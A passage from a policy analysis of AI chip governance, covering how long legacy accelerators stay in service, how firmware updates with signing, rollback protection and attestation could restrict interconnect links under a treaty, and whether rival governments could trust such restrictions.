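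The next transition went the same way. Blackwell has largely displaced the H100 and H200 in new sales, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Yet Nvidia still sold about 150,000 of the older chips between July and October 2025, up to a year after the first Blackwells shipped.

In the third quarter of 2025, chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei supplied about two-fifths of the computing power sold, or somewhat more than a third after allowing for Epoch AI's later correction to Amazon's figures. If Nvidia alone adopted a link restriction and the others kept their share, chips without the restriction would always supply at least that fraction of computing power.

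A small change to the formula captures this. If a fraction p of new computing power stays unrestricted and nothing retires, then:

legacy share = p + (1 − p) ÷ G^t

If the total stock of chips grows 2.6-fold each year (G = 2.6) and 5% of new chips are unrestricted (p = 5%), legacy chips fall to 10% of the stock after 3.1 years, compared with 2.4 years if all new chips are restricted. If 10% of new chips are unrestricted, the legacy share never falls to 10%. The number of legacy chips also rises every year, because each new unrestricted chip counts as a legacy chip.

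Huawei is the most important manufacturer here. CNAS was encouraged that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, because only those countries need to agree to build in the mechanisms. Huawei's chips are less advanced, but it makes many of them. Its 2025 output alone was enough for one to four example violations, depending on the estimate. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is ending, and that it may last no longer than the development work. A treaty would need to set one date after which no party may make unrestricted accelerators, including older designs still in production.

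### How long accelerators last

Evidence on the retirement rate is weaker than evidence on growth. Epoch AI gives a typical life for an Nvidia chip of between three and six years in one of its methodologies and cites estimates from three to more than nine years in another. For its reconstruction of the Nvidia stock, it settled on an average of five years, between the results of two studies of failures in large clusters:

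- Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia chips for six years. On average, a chip ran for 2.9 years between failures.
- Grattafiori and colleagues (2024), who described the training of Llama 3.1 405B, reported 268 failures related to accelerators in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is one failure for every nine years of a chip's running time.

Chips are often restarted or repaired after a failure, so both figures are lower bounds on how long chips last. The chips also date from different decades and ran in different conditions. The H100 result covers less than two months on fairly new hardware, so it can't show what happens to an H100 in its seventh year.

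Wear would hardly slow a violator. At the failure rate in the Llama run, a cluster of 145,000 H100s would have about 44 failures a day, or 4,400 in 100 days. Even if every failure destroyed a chip, the violator would lose 3% of its cluster and could cover the loss with spares.

Owners can also retire working chips when that makes financial sense. Large cloud companies usually depreciate servers over five or six years, but the servers keep working after that. Rental contracts also discourage early retirement. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's contracts are reportedly mostly long-term, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years while newer ones are added.

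Market prices also suggest that old chips will stay in use. Epoch AI assumed that the price of an accelerator falls by 30% a year, in line with reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. The market has since tightened, and an H100 cost more to rent in May 2026 than several years earlier, according to analyses cited by CNAS (2026), even though newer chips do the same work more efficiently. An owner who can rent out a three-year-old chip at a rising price has no reason to scrap it.

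The strongest reason for owners to retire old chips is the electricity they use. By the ratings in Epoch AI's sales data, an A100 draws about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent of computing power, compared with 700 for an H100 and about 475 for a B200. An operator with a fixed power supply could get 2.7 times the computing power by replacing A100s with B200s. But the operator has to be able to get B200s, and CNAS reports that company leaders planning to expand keep naming chip manufacturing as the bottleneck.

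Chips that an owner removes for this reason are often resold. Epoch AI calculates that, if chips stay in their first data centre for three years, resold chips should make up less than a twelfth of Nvidia's total computing power. For a treaty's purposes, a resold chip is still in use, probably by a smaller and less visible owner, so counting the chips that leave large data centres would overstate d.

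A treaty would probably lower d as well. Once manufacturers stopped making unrestricted accelerators, legacy chips would be the only ones operators could join into a large cluster. Anyone who wanted to build such a cluster, legally or not, would pay more for them, and owners would keep them longer.

### The share falls while the number barely changes

A chip generation's share of total computing power can fall sharply while most of its computing power remains in service. According to Epoch AI's reconstruction, the Volta generation, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, fell from 74% of Nvidia's total computing power in late 2020 to 2% four years later, while the computing power of the Voltas still in service fell by only about a fifth. The remaining Voltas were equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, more than half the size of the example violation. Ampere's share fell from 86% to 21% between early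 2023 and late 2024, but its computing power hardly changed and was still equivalent to more than 800,000 H100s.

Epoch AI calculated those retirements by assuming that chips last five years, rather than observing them. Even if chips have shorter lives, the old chips' share of the total is still a poor measure of safety, because the total grew fourfold in the same seven quarters, which would have lowered the share whatever happened to the old chips.

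A treaty that limits training runs to a fixed size has to account for the number of legacy chips, even when they are a small share of the total. Suppose all new chips were restricted from the end of September 2026, when the world's stock was about 40 million H100-equivalents by extrapolation. At current growth, and with no retirements, legacy chips would fall to 10% of the total in early 2029, but there would still be 40 million H100-equivalents of them, enough for about 275 example violations.

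At a constant d of 0.2, retirement alone would reduce 40 million chips to 145,000 in 28 years. But a constant rate treats an old chip as no more likely to fail than a new one. Epoch AI's reconstruction instead uses a bell curve, with chip lives averaging five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that assumption, 40 million new chips would fall below 145,000 in about nine years.

The choice also changes the frozen case in the table. If all the legacy chips were new when the freeze began, their share would fall to 50% after 5 years and 10% after 6.9 years with the bell curve, compared with 3.5 and 11.5 years at a constant rate. The bell curve is probably more realistic for chips in heavy use, but it is a poor guide to what a violator could do, because a government could store legacy chips unpowered and run them only when needed. Inspectors should plan on the longer period unless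 they can confirm that retired chips no longer exist.

Legacy chips' share of a country's computing power still affects how disruptive it would be to retire them. Giving them up would cripple the country's AI services if they made up half of its computing power, but if they made up a tenth, it would lose about as much capacity as it adds in six weeks at current growth. Waiting therefore makes retirement less disruptive, though it does not make the remaining chips any less dangerous.

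### What delay costs

Each year of delay before the first restricted chip ships adds another year of production to the legacy stock. After two years of delay, the legacy stock is four times as large if the total doubles each year, and almost seven times as large if the total grows 2.6 times a year. The turnover model doesn't show this because it counts time from the arrival of restricted chips, and the legacy share then takes the same time to fall to 10% however long the delay was.

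CNAS published its estimate in January 2024, so its shortest timetable ended in mid-2025, but no accelerator has a link restriction yet. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of the total at the end of the year had been added that year.

The two ends of CNAS's range lead to very different legacy stocks for the same reason. Suppose the total is 40 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026 and only doubles each year. The legacy stock would stop growing at about 113 million if restricted chips shipped after 18 months, and at 640 million if they shipped after four years. Growth is hard to predict that far ahead, but even if the total rose only 50% a year, the extra two and a half years would multiply the legacy stock by 2.8.

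| Time until restricted chips ship | Legacy stock if total grows 1.5-fold a year | If it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 73 million | 113 million |
| 2 years | 90 million | 160 million |
| 4 years | 200 million | 640 million |

The figures are in H100-equivalents and start from 40 million.

Building the restriction into chips before any treaty exists could shorten the delay. CNAS points out that governments could require the security features now and leave them switched off until they are needed. A treaty could then restrict every chip sold in the meantime. The other parties would still have to accept that the features worked, and a rival government might refuse to trust features it had no part in testing. A manufacturer that wanted its chips to qualify would therefore need to open the design to inspection early.

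### When the treaty also slows production

Some governments that want an interconnect cap may also want to limit how many accelerators anyone makes. The two aims conflict because slower production means fewer restricted chips to dilute the legacy ones. In the table, cutting growth from 2.6 times to 1.25 times a year more than doubles the wait for the 10% mark, even if a fifth of legacy chips' computing power leaves service each year (a five-year average life). A shortage of new chips would also encourage owners to keep old ones running. If that lowered d to 0.1, the frozen case would take 23 years to reach the 10% mark.

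In the extreme case, if a treaty halted production completely, no restricted chips would enter use, so the legacy share would stay at 100% while the number of chips slowly fell. Such a treaty could not rely on turnover and would need to restrict, confine or retire the existing chips.

A treaty could ease the conflict by capping total computing power while letting owners swap legacy chips for restricted ones of equal power. The legacy share would then fall as fast as factories could supply replacements. The stock tripled in 2025, which implies that the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. At that rate, replacing a legacy stock of 40 million would take about three years, while ordinary retirement would take 11.5 years to reduce it to 10%. However, owners would have to hand over working chips, and someone would have to confirm that those chips had left service.

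Unlimited production of restricted chips also has a drawback. Each new chip adds computing power that a violator can use to generate training text, so fast growth lowers the legacy share but also reduces the number of legacy chips needed for a violation.

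## How a firmware update could restrict links on chips already sold

Tens of millions of legacy accelerators will still be able to join large clusters, however fast restricted chips arrive. New firmware might restrict them without any change to the hardware, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected this to work for links. The most detailed public design, in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), is for a simpler control called offline licensing, in which firmware stops a chip from running unless a regulator has authorised it. A link restriction could use most of the same procedure, but the step that limits the links would need a new design.

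### The update, step by step

The chip's maker first writes a new version of the firmware, called an image, and signs it with a private key. Each chip can use the signature to confirm that the maker approved this exact image. A chip that checks signatures won't load an image the maker hasn't signed, so the update has to come from the maker.

The list of permitted partners would probably be separate from the firmware image. Ten million chips in pods of 128 would need about 78,000 different lists, and an operator who replaced a broken chip would need a new list. The maker could give every chip of a model the same image, and a regulator could send each chip its list in a small signed file. Petrie's licences, which work this way, each name a single chip, carry a serial number so that the owner can't use them twice, and authorise a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.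 The signed firmware contains the regulator's public key, so an owner can't swap in another. A pod list could use the same format, with the identities of the other chips in place of the clock cycles.

The owner then installs the image and restarts the chip. Operators already install updates this way, and NVIDIA (2024) publishes a firmware update guide for the DGX H100, its eight-chip server. According to the Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes, a separate security controller checks the H100's firmware and lets the chip start only if the firmware is genuine. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia paper, states that hardware then blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

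A signature check doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the restriction, because the maker signed that version too. The chip also needs rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and sets the oldest version the chip will load. If the counter is at 12, the chip won't load version 11. Petrie would have owners raise the counter when they first install the restricted version. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has a similar rule for H100 servers that use its Secure AI features, listing a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported after version 1.8.0. "Unsupported" could mean that the chip rejects the old firmware, or only that Nvidia won't help an owner who installs it.

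The counter sets a minimum version number, so any signed image with a higher number will also load. If version 12 has a flaw that lets owners switch off the link restriction, a chip whose counter stays at 12 can keep running it after the maker has released a fix. If the maker signed an unrestricted version 13 for customers outside the treaty, that version would also load on every restricted chip of the same model, unless the image worked only on particular chips.

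Old pod lists need a counter too, because an owner with several valid lists for one chip could move it between pods at will. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, which a chip can blow only once, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama run, a pod of 128 would have about 14 failures a year. If every failure meant a replacement chip and a new list, each chip that stayed in the pod would use about 70 fuses in five years. Most failures don't destroy the chip, so the real number would be lower. Petrie also suggests an alternative that needs no record, in which the chip sends the regulator a request containing random data at each start-up and runs only when it gets that request back signed.

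Once updated, the firmware can apply the restriction every time the chip starts. It could slow all of the chip's links, or allow fast links only to chips on an approved list. Nvidia's software can already slow links in a similar way. Nvidia's *NvLink Methods* documents a command that sets a reduced-bandwidth mode for the whole system on chips of the H100's generation or newer, and another that sets it chip by chip from Blackwell onwards. But the system-wide command needs only administrator rights on the server, which the owner has. A treaty version would have to move the setting into signed firmware that the owner can't override.

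Older chips give users less control over their links. In *Disable individual links of NVLink 2.0*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked how to switch off single links or lower their speed and was told it isn't possible. Nvidia might still be able to do it in firmware. Tenstorrent, a smaller maker of accelerators, has shown that firmware can control links this way. According to Zephyr Project's *Infinitely Scalable Blackhole™ PCIe Boards*, a controller inside Tenstorrent's Blackhole chip switches on the high-speed connections. A later firmware release added two alternative link speeds and a routine that shuts a port when repairs fail.

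Allowing links only to listed chips is harder. Nvidia's software can report the type and address of the device at the other end of an NVLink connection, but an address doesn't prove identity. Each H100 has its own key fused into it, and new firmware might use that key to prove the chip's identity when a neighbour challenges it. In the standard eight-chip server, though, each chip connects directly to a switch that passes data among all eight, so the switch would need new firmware too.

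The chip then has to show an outsider what it is running. It does this through attestation, in which it signs a report with its fused key. NVIDIA runs a public web service that supplies certificates for checking these reports. Petrie wasn't sure whether the report includes the rollback counter and proposed adding it if not. For a link restriction, the report would also need to include the serial number of the current pod list. The inspector should send a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that the owner can't hand over an old report.

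Finally, the inspector compares the reports with the baseline declaration. If a country declared 4,000 legacy chips in pods of up to 128, the inspector should receive one report from each chip. The reports should show at least 32 lists, with no chip on more than one. A missing report could mean that the chip is broken or that the country never updated it. The check does not cover chips left out of the declaration.

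### Petrie's timetable

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a firmware-only proof of concept in 3 months and a more robust version in 6. He thought the update could, in the best case, reach new chips and chips already sold within 12 months. He called the development estimate rough because the relevant details of the chips aren't public.

Nobody appears to have published a working version in the two years since. Petrie's next design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moved the control into thousands of small circuits in future chips. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip usage meters among the mechanisms without working prototypes.

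Firmware that does more than license the chip is expected to take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimated two to five years for firmware that limits chips to approved functions, such as a ban on training across more than 16 chips. That is about as long as CNAS's range for hardening new chips, so a firmware link restriction might arrive no sooner than the first new chips with restricted links. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that anyone could make such limits robust on existing hardware, especially without licences that expire and force regular updates.

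A firmware update would have the advantage of reaching chips already sold. This matters most where countries can't buy the newest accelerators and will keep their old ones for longer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this argument for security hardware that owners add to existing chips.

### Why links are harder to restrict than use

A licence needs a usage meter and a way to stop the chip. Petrie chose clock cycles as the measure partly because every AI chip can count them. When a chip has used up its allowance, it does nothing until it receives another licence. The firmware doesn't need information about what the chip is computing or where the results go.

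A link restriction has to leave the chip working and let data flow to some places but not others. Data can leave an H100 through NVLink or through PCIe, which is the standard connection between a chip and the rest of its server. The main processor and the network adapter both connect to the chip through PCIe, so data bound for another server normally leaves that way.

Restricting NVLink alone would achieve very little, because ordinary training already sends gradients between servers through network adapters. If 128 chips hold one copy of Llama 3.1 405B, each chip has about 3.2 billion gradients to send, or 3.2 gigabytes at one byte each. An adapter that carries 50 gigabytes per second can send them in less than a tenth of a second, and the chips have to do this only once every few seconds.

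Chips inside one server can also fall back on PCIe. *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* (2026) describes servers with four H100s in two linked pairs, where all traffic between the pairs goes over PCIe. Chips can even exchange training traffic through the main processor. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues combined chips from the two makers by forwarding data through the processors and over several network adapters at once, then added a direct route to improve performance.

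The firmware therefore has to limit PCIe as well. It can't separate permitted PCIe traffic from forbidden traffic, because once data reaches the server's memory, the owner's software can send it anywhere.

If a pod is a single server, this doesn't matter much. All the legal fast traffic stays on NVLink, so the firmware can limit everything that crosses PCIe. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, the H100 already has counters for data crossing NVLink and PCIe. The firmware could meter bytes much as Petrie's licence meters clock cycles. Ansari considers the counters weak against a determined opponent, because firmware interfaces expose them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

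Each chip's data allowance would have to be small. Chips can pass data to a neighbour over NVLink and send it out through the neighbour's network adapter, so the limit has to hold for the server as a whole. To hold an eight-chip server to 1 gigabyte per second, the figure on which the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comment, each chip could send only 125 megabytes per second. Lowering the speed of the PCIe connection wouldn't be enough, because its slowest standard setting carries 250 megabytes per second, or 2 gigabytes per second for eight chips. The processor also uses PCIe to load the model and send the chip instructions, so a limit as tight as the one in Scher and Thiergart's example, 8,000 times lower, might leave too little capacity for normal work.

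A pod of 128 H100s spans 16 servers, so its chips have to exchange data at full speed over the same PCIe connections and network adapters that a violator would use to reach other pods. The firmware could encrypt everything that leaves a chip so that only chips on its list can read it, as in O'Gara and colleagues' variant. But the H100's existing encryption looks slow. As Nertney describes it, one side places the encrypted data in a holding area in the server's memory, and the other copies it out and decrypts it. It is unclear whether this could keep up with a 16-server pod.

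Pods of eight would be easier to enforce but would limit the models legal users could run. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per parameter but too little for much larger models. Blackwell racks join up to 72 chips over NVLink, so their firmware could allow far bigger pods while keeping PCIe slow. A drafter who wants to rely on firmware might therefore set the pod size by chip generation, with eight for the H100 and 72 for a Blackwell rack.

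Ansari's ratings reflect the gap between the two kinds of control, with on-chip metering, which a licence needs, one step above limits on networking inside the chip. Makers could also restrict the network adapter, which has its own firmware, but an owner can replace Nvidia's adapter with another company's. Limits on the adapter therefore depend on controlling the equipment around the chip, which a later section covers.

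### Which chips have the required features

Petrie rated three features as highly important: a signature check on firmware, rollback protection, and permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change. He gave attestation medium importance for a licence. Attestation matters more for a treaty, because the inspector has no other quick way to confirm that a chip has the new firmware.

| Accelerator | Signature or authenticity check | Rollback protection | Secure permanent memory | Attestation |
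|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nvidia A100 | Yes, plus an outside controller in some servers | Can reject withdrawn firmware where that controller is present | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nvidia H100 | Yes | Yes | Implied by rollback protection, spare space unknown | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
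| AMD Instinct, Google TPU, Huawei Ascend | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The Nvidia entries combine Nertney's account of four generations with the product brief that Petrie quotes. "Not stated" means that neither source mentions the feature for that generation, and "not checked" means that the chip's documentation hasn't yet been compared with Petrie's list. The memory entry rests on Petrie's inference that a chip with rollback protection must have somewhere safe to keep the counter. The brief covers the H100 NVL, one version of the H100, and doesn't give the amount of free space.

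Corsec, Nvidia's partner in the process, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100's cryptography also passed an outside check against a US government standard. It passed at Level 2, the second lowest of four levels. The next section covers whether a rival government could rely on any of this.

The A100 is the most worrying gap among the Nvidia chips, because its generation still had enough computing power for five example violations at the end of 2024. If an update can't permanently block the A100's old firmware, an owner could install the restricted version for an inspection and remove it afterwards. Huawei's chips present an earlier problem, because Huawei would have to write and sign the new firmware itself.

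### Makers that have limited their own chips

Tenstorrent has already used firmware to reduce the capacity of accelerators that customers already had. Its p150 card originally had 140 cores, the units that do the arithmetic. In January 2026 the company began shipping the card with 120. According to Tenstorrent's *v19.5.0* release notes, that version and later ones also reduce all existing cards to 120, so that software finds the same layout on every card, and the effect on typical work is 1–2%. Tom's Hardware reported that the company apparently told customers by email and didn't explain why it was reducing the number of cores in the first place.

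This shows that a maker can disable part of a sold chip through an ordinary update, but not that it can force owners to install the update. The release notes list no block on returning to version 19.4, and an owner who stays on old firmware keeps all 140 cores. But the same release makes the links between cards more stable, so an owner who wants that improvement has to accept the loss of cores. A treaty could use the same incentive to get owners to install link restrictions.

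Nvidia's best-known limit, a restriction on cryptocurrency mining, did not reach cards already sold. The company built it into new GeForce gaming cards in 2021, starting with the RTX 3060, and later that year extended it to newly made cards of other models. Within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of its driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, that lifted the limit. One careless release with a valid signature could undo a treaty's firmware restriction in the same way. Petrie thought offline licensing would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit because the firmware wouldn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip was doing.

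The closest precedent for restricting links is the A800, the Chinese version of the A100. US export rules of October 2022 covered powerful chips whose links carried 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia gave the A800 slower links. According to the technology site besthub.dev, a secondary source, the A100's NVLink carries 600 gigabytes per second and the A800's carries 400. The H800 was a similar variant of the H100.

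Nvidia doesn't appear to have published how it set either limit. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 gigabytes per second each. The A800's limit of 400 gigabytes per second equals the capacity of eight, so Nvidia may simply have switched off the other four. If it did this permanently in the factory, the A800 is a precedent only for restricting new chips. If it used firmware, the same method might work on A100s already in use. Nvidia could settle this by disclosing the method, and a negotiator should ask for it early. Either way, the A800's slower links would not amount to an interconnect cap, because chips in different servers could still train together over the network.

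In all these cases the maker acted alone, and owners had little reason to resist or could avoid the limit by keeping an older product. A treaty would require owners to give up the ability to train large models. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update by law where they can, or make it a condition of easier export approval for future chips. Makers could also make the warranty depend on it. These measures would work on large companies that buy new accelerators every year. They would have little effect on smuggled chips, whose owners have no warranty to lose and can't ask for export approval, and a legacy chip that never receives the update will keep working as before.

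## Whether another country could trust a firmware restriction

A government that relied on firmware to limit another country's chips would have to check every stage of the update, and most of its evidence would come from the country it suspected. The difficulty depends on who made the chips. Washington could ask Nvidia, an American company, for help checking its accelerators in Shenzhen. If Beijing were checking Nvidia accelerators in Texas, the chips, their owner and their maker would all be under the jurisdiction of the government it distrusted.

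### Did every chip get the update?

An inspector can use signed reports to compare the updated chips with the declared ones, but only if the chips can produce them. On Nvidia's chips, this requires confidential computing, a mode in which a chip encrypts its data and proves to a remote customer which software it is running. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the feature, Nvidia introduced it with the Hopper generation. An inspector would probably get no signed report from an A100, which predates Hopper, and would have to visit the site to learn which firmware it runs.

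Blackwell chips are better equipped. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers that encrypt both the NVLink connections between accelerators and the PCIe connection to the processor. The chip releases its encryption session keys only after the attestation reports pass their checks. A link restriction needs a similar check before a chip opens its fast links. As recently as April 2026, Ansari described the lack of support for several chips at once as the main limitation of confidential computing.

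Owners can also leave confidential computing off and use the chip as an ordinary accelerator, so the treaty firmware would have to sign reports in every mode. Baker and colleagues count switching off an optional security feature as tampering, which the chip would need to record.

An owner might also use one chip to respond to checks meant for several. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't depend on the chip's maker. The check identifies a chip by small differences in its timing and uses evidence from the network to reject false claims about where the chip is. This could help an inspector who distrusts Nvidia's keys, but it doesn't show which firmware the chip is running.

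### Could the owner undo it?

Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling the old firmware. The owner could still attack the hardware that enforces the restriction or look for a flaw in the new firmware.

Petrie was somewhat reassured in 2024 by the difficulty of hardware attacks, which he wrote might need expensive equipment and could be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. At an illustrative rate of 100 chips a day, a workshop would need 40 days to alter the 4,000 legacy chips in the earlier example and about four years to alter the 145,000 H100s in the example violation.

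A government could open ten workshops and finish in five months. The cost would hardly deter it either. Those H100s are worth about $3.6 billion at $25,000 each, so spending another $1,000 on each would add only 4%. Petrie's argument therefore applies much better to a smuggler than to a state. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade a treaty, and they want safeguards that would make a forbidden training run take over 100 times longer.

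Petrie was more cautious a year later. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, he conceded that firmware designs could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure, which an attacker has to defeat only once on each chip. He proposed building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into future chips. Each block would control a minor but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. It would check licences for itself, as the firmware does for the whole chip in his earlier design, and would stop working when its allowance ran out. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

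Petrie estimated that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks this is too few once designers add protection against the attacks that smartcard makers already face. Ansari may be right, but blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5% of the chip. The blocks can't help with legacy chips, though, and Petrie designed them mainly to stop a well-funded non-state group with a secret project of perhaps $1 billion. He treated stopping a state with its own chips as a more ambitious goal.

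A flaw in the signed firmware could be worse than any hardware attack, because the same exploit would work on every chip of that model and leave no physical marks. The chip's report would be genuine and would correctly list the approved version, since the chip would still be running it. Once the flaw became known, the maker could release a fix and inspectors could require it. Until then, the owner would have an unrestricted cluster while the chips' reports showed compliance.

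Some flaws can't be fixed because makers store a chip's first instructions in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Could the owner forge the reports?

A chip signs its reports with a key. Someone who copied that key could forge the reports on another computer while the real chip worked in a forbidden cluster. Scher and Thiergart found it unclear how well Nvidia protects the H100's key. They judged that existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states, partly because the chips don't appear to have undergone extremely rigorous testing.

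*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that the protected areas of current processors defend against hostile software but not against someone who physically holds the machine. Chip makers have even given up some physical protection for speed. A valid report from a chip is therefore good evidence only if the reader also trusts the place where the chip is kept.

Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Cloud customers can accept this because they trust companies such as Microsoft and Google to guard their buildings, but a treaty inspector can't, because the building belongs to the party under suspicion.

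The full check that the Blackwell study describes also combines a report from the Nvidia chip with one from the server's Intel processor, so an inspector who used it would depend on the security of both. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found ways around Intel's earlier protected-execution technology. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind.

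Baker's team interviewed 18 experts, and the hardware security specialists among them often said that chips would be safer with a hardware security module, a part of the chip used only for security. Nvidia's accelerators lack one and rely on a processor that also has other duties, which make it harder to secure. A separate controller checks the H100's firmware at start-up, which helps, but the accelerator's own processor still has those other duties.

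A dedicated security module would not remove the doubt. One expert said that researchers had broken the security of every such module they had obtained. The H100's certificate under a US government standard offers limited reassurance. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification, and a Chinese inspector might not accept an American standard.

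Some evidence suggests that a firmware restriction could be secure enough to trust. People used to break the start-up protection of iPhones routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated in years. Baker and colleagues also allow that existing chips may be secure enough. However, their report is a working paper without formal peer review, and their experts described the industry's practices more than the results of tests on the H100. A government would need those tests before signing a treaty.

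### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari thinks negotiators ask too much when they demand chips that nobody can break into. For a company or a smuggler, he argues, breaking the restriction only has to cost more than complying. For a state, it is enough that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later. He compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to make sure that someone notices if nuclear material is diverted but doesn't make diversion impossible.

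Sampling makes this more practical than it sounds. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a factory that tests one in every 1,000 new security devices. If someone has tampered with 1,000 of them, the testers have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The chance of picking at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the fraction tested and n is the number of altered devices. If inspectors tested accelerators at the same rate, they would have a 98% chance of picking at least one of 4,000 altered chips. They might not recognise tampering when they saw it. If they noticed it only one time in ten, their chance of catching the 4,000 would fall to 33%, but they would still be almost certain to catch a violator who had altered 145,000.

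Inspecting a sample of chips works best against the large violations that matter most, provided that tampering leaves marks. Legacy chips are poorly suited to this because their makers didn't design them to show tampering. Inspectors could seal existing servers instead, but this would require more access to the data centre. Neither seals nor sampling would reveal that an owner was exploiting a flaw in approved firmware.

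Scher and Thiergart doubt that a restriction inside existing chips can hold against a state, while Ansari proposes to catch the state afterwards, so they disagree less than they seem to. If inspectors have to visit the site and examine the servers anyway, firmware becomes an extra safeguard that makes cheating slower and more complicated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise predicts that legacy chips will run for years with limited guarantees or none, even if their owners can add some protections.

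### Could a government order an exempt version?

The company that signs the firmware could undo the restriction more easily than any chip owner could. Petrie lists the risks that a thief could steal the company's signing key or an employee could plant a hidden weakness, either of which could make altered firmware look genuine. A government could also order the company to undo the restriction.

Companies sometimes resist government demands for access to their products. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* recalls that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, publicly fought the FBI over access to iPhones after the mass shooting in San Bernardino. A rival government would find little reassurance in this, because it would never hear about a company that quietly agreed. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency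 deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

Inspectors who knew the approved firmware's measurement could detect an openly exempt version, because the chip's report contains a measurement of the firmware it loaded. A government would be harder to catch if it had the maker hide a weakness in the approved version. The maker also keeps the list of keys that inspectors use to check signatures, so the government could have the maker add keys that belong to no real chip.

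One remedy is to take the power to approve firmware away from the maker. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to cancel the maker's key and give its authority to a verifier chosen by the parties. Petrie suggests requiring licences to carry signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them. A treaty could apply the same rule to pod lists fairly easily, because the new firmware would check those signatures. Applying it to the firmware itself is harder on chips already sold, because the hardware that checks the firmware was built to accept the maker's signature.

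The other remedy is to publish the firmware's source code. Experts from both countries could read it, and each country could build the image from the source and confirm that it matches the one on the chips. Aarne and Petrie think firmware and logical chip designs are easier to review after the fact than physical defences. They point to open projects such as OpenTitan, which develops security chips, and seL4, a small operating-system core, although such projects usually have few resources. They also warn that a clever designer can leave a weakness that reviewers miss, so each design choice should come with a detailed justification.

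Even if the firmware were open and a government trusted every line of it, the government would still have to trust the circuits that load it and sign the reports. Nvidia would need to disclose far more to show whether those circuits can be trusted.

### When the maker and the chips are in the same country

American companies design and own most of the world's AI accelerators, so Chinese inspectors would have to take those companies' word for almost all the data from these chips. American inspectors would face the same problem with Huawei's chips in China.

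Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the most serious threat from a state, because a weakness added during design or manufacture reaches a whole production run. Legacy chips are a little safer in one respect, because their makers designed them before the treaty existed, so nobody is likely to have built in a weakness to evade it. But chips contain accidental flaws, and their makers often learn of them first. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it disclosed for 2024. A government could ask a domestic chip maker for its list of unfixed flaws and tell no one.

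Secrecy would be harder to keep if the plan required new hardware. A chip manufacturing specialist told Baker's team that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A hidden flaw in firmware could involve far fewer people.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor and have the device lock itself if the two disagreed. Each side would then need to trust only its own processor and the enclosure around both. This requires extra hardware, so it can't make a firmware-only restriction trustworthy.

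### China's objections to the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" because it was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator's statement, translated in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gave the legal basis as China's laws on network security, data security and personal information.

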